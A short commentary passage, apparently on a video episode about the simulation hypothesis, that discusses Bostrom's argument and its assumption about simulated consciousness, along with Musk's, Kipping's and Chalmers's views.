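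The formula does not give values for f and N, so it cannot by itself show that we are simulated. Elon Musk did not address this problem in 2016 when he put the odds that we live in "base reality" at one in billions, as Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* recounts. In the same article, the astronomer David Kipping puts the odds at about 50–50. He combines Bostrom's first two statements into one hypothesis and starts by giving it the same probability as the third, which largely determines his answer.

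Bostrom also assumes that a computer could produce conscious experience by simulating a brain in enough detail. If consciousness requires biology, simulated people would have no experiences. We have experiences, so we could not be among them. Anyone who is sure that AI can never be conscious should therefore reject the simulation argument. An episode about simulation that left out this assumption would omit its closest link to Aperture's video on consciousness.

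Being simulated would not necessarily make our world fake. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Chalmers*, Chalmers says he thinks a simulated table would be a real table made of bits, and he rejects the standard view that it would not be real.
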